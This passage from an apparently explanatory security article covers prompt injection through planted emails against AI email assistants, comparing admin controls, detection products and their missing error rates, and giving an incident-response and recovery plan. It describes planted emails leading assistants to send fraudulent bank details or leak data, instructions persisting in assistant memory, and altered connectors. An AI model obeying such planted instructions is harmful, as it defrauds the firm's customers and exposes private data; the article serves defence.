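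| | Claude with Gmail | ChatGPT with email |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the mailbox | An owner must enable it on Team and Enterprise plans | Apps are on by default in Business; Enterprise starts with a selected set |
| Approval before sending | Required by default outside Auto mode | May be required, depending on the settings and the action |
| Administrator's controls | Require approval or disable the connector | Set when ChatGPT asks, disable the app or, where supported, switch off particular actions |

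The clerk's firm could use these controls to let the assistant draft and search but require approval for every send. It should also check for assistants that start work without a request. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives. An attacker's email would start such a task itself, so he wouldn't have to wait for the clerk to ask a question that leads the assistant to it. The investigator would then have no request from that morning to compare with the outgoing message, only the instruction the clerk gave when she set up the task.

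### Products that claim to notice

Several companies sell software that is supposed to recognise unusual behaviour by an assistant. The email-security company Abnormal AI builds a profile of each identity, and claims in *The Instructions Hidden in the Email Your Copilot Read* (2026) that an assistant that suddenly forwards financial data will stand out from its profile. Huntress recommends recording which applications and data each agent normally uses and investigating any departure. DTEX's *Uncovering the Top Risks of AI Agents and How to Mitigate Them* concentrates on web traffic and programs that control the mouse and keyboard, whose actions can otherwise be hard to tell from an employee's.

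None of these three accounts gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate. Without a false-positive rate, a firm cannot estimate how many false alerts it would have to review. Accounts clerks routinely forward invoices, so a profile of a clerk's assistant would need to distinguish between recipients as well as types of data.

Microsoft has a similar product, which monitors AI agents and the risks they pose. Microsoft (2026) planned to make it generally available between mid-June and the end of July for customers with Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365. Unlike the others, Anthropic has published error rates. In a test with the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic's automated check missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after improvements, but these were attacks on coding sessions.

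Before buying such a product, a firm could run it silently on a month of its own mail and count the alerts. It could also use test accounts to send harmless messages that imitate a theft and a payment fraud. These tests would at least show whether the product detects the two attacks described here and how many of the clerk's ordinary emails it also flags.

### From the first alert to recovery

When the customer telephones, the clerk's firm doesn't yet know whether a planted email, an altered connector, an intruder or a simple mistake caused the message. It can act before it knows:

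1. **Stop further messages.** The security team suspends the assistant's access and holds mail waiting to leave the clerk's account. It also disables any task that starts automatically.
2. **Warn the recipients.** Someone telephones every customer who received the new bank details, using numbers from the firm's own records. If a customer has already paid, the firm and the customer contact their banks at once.
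3. **Preserve the evidence.** The team saves the outgoing message with its delivery log, the assistant's session and memory, the inbox rules and the emails the assistant had read.

The first two steps should happen at the same time, by different people if possible. Because the message passed the sender checks, customers have no technical reason to doubt it. A correction from the same mailbox could look like another fraud, and an intruder's inbox rule could hide the customers' replies. Colleagues who received a message need a warning too, because their assistants may read that message.

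Deleting everything suspicious straight away can destroy evidence. For example, when Claude retrieves mail during a chat, Anthropic stores the mail with that chat, so deleting the chat also deletes the stored mail. The firm should save a copy of the evidence first, then remove the planted email from the clerk's mailbox so that the assistant can't read it again.

The investigator works backwards from the message. A planted email would leave three traces in the assistant's log: an ordinary request from the clerk, an outside email among the content the assistant read, and then a tool call she hadn't asked for. If the tool call lists one recipient and the delivery log shows two, the connector is the likely cause. A message in the mail log with no matching assistant session suggests that someone copied the token, although a gap in the assistant's log could look the same. Requests the clerk doesn't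 recognise point to an intruder in her account. If she asked for a message to Anna and the assistant chose the wrong Anna, the firm can probably end the investigation there.

Many firms would begin by changing the clerk's password. That is necessary if an intruder knows it, but other forms of access can survive.

| What may remain | Why a new password may not be enough | What to do |
|---|---|---|
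| Access tokens and service-account keys | Some stay valid after a password change | Revoke them with the mail provider and disconnect the assistant |
| Forwarding rules and filters | They belong to the mailbox and keep running | Compare them with the audit log and remove unknown ones |
| Assistant memory | The assistant stores it separately from the account's password | Inspect it and delete planted instructions |
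| The planted email | The assistant can retrieve it again | Remove it from every affected mailbox |
| An altered connector | It changes messages that the clerk really wants to send | Remove it, replace its credentials and install a verified version |

OpenAI says that changing a permission setting in ChatGPT does not revoke access already granted to the mail account. It adds that disconnecting one account can leave other connections active, and that users have to delete saved memories separately. For Claude, Anthropic describes how to disconnect the service and delete its connections in the user's Google account. The Drift customers faced the same problem of persistent access on a larger scale, because their tokens worked until somebody revoked them.

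Inbox rules are worth checking separately because some assistants can create them. Google Cloud documents a Gmail connector that can create and delete filters as well as send mail. Exchange's audit log records new and changed inbox rules with their settings, so the investigator can look for any that appeared after the planted email arrived. The assistant's memory is worth checking too, because the instructions saved in the CoSnitch attack survived a password change.

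The team should then search all 5,000 mailboxes for the planted email, and search the delivery log for the attacker's address and account number. If 30 other assistants read the email, the team should also telephone the people who received email from those assistants' users. If the investigator finds that the assistant sent out private data, the team has to tell the people and firms concerned what the attacker now has, even though no payment has gone to the wrong account. A supplier whose invoices the attacker has stolen can expect convincing fraudulent emails that quote real amounts and dates.

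The firm reconnects the clerk's assistant last, with a new token and only the permissions it needs, and requires approval for every message it sends. Before the clerk uses it on real mail, someone sends the test account another harmless planted email and checks that the assistant ignores it, that any unwanted message stops at the approval step, and that the log shows what happened.
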